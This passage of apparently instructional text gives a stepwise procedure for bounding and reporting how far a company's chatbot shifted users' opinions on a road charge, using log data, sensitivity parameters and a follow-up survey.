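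Most estimates of AI influence won't have such a wide margin. Reasonable people can disagree about whether a tipping point of 4.5 points is plausible, and an analyst who wants a robust result can call any value extreme. It helps to write down the plausible values, and the reasons for them, before computing the estimate.

### A reporting sequence for a log study

Suppose the company wants to report how far its chatbot has moved opinion on the road charge, on average across all 10,000 users as they actually behave. The true figure is 0.144 points. The company has the log, knows which users are engaged, and could proceed as follows.

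1. Define the estimand and count the people at each stage. Of the 10,000 users, 480 raised the charge and 160 of those have a later view on record. Counting the other 9,520 as zero is correct only if the chatbot never brought up the charge with them, so the company should search its replies for cases where it did.
2. Report the worst-case range and explain its limits. If silent users shifted by between −10 and 20 points, the average is between −0.25 and 0.71.
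3. Add assumptions one at a time, starting with the easiest to defend. If the reply turned nobody against the charge, the lower end rises to 0.07. If silent users also shifted no more than continuers of the same type, the upper end falls to 0.144.
4. Give the single estimate that follows if later views are missing at random, and list the features it depends on. Here it is 0.144 with user type and 0.204 without it.
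5. Relax that assumption. With Λ at 2, the estimate ranges from 0.12 to 0.18. If silent users shifted by d points less than continuers of their type, it is 0.144 − 0.032d, which reaches zero at d = 4.5.
6. Report the outside evidence, including any that is unfavourable. This means the result for every negative control the company tried, the follow-up survey's response rate, and what the survey does to the range. With answers from 20 of 40 silent users, the worst-case range becomes −0.05 to 0.43.
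7. Give sampling error separately for each range and estimate, so that a large log doesn't make the assumptions look more certain than they are.

The company should headline the narrowest range whose assumptions it can defend. If it has good evidence that its replies don't provoke a backlash, that range might be 0.07 to 0.71 points, with an estimate of 0.144 if silent users responded like continuers of their own type.
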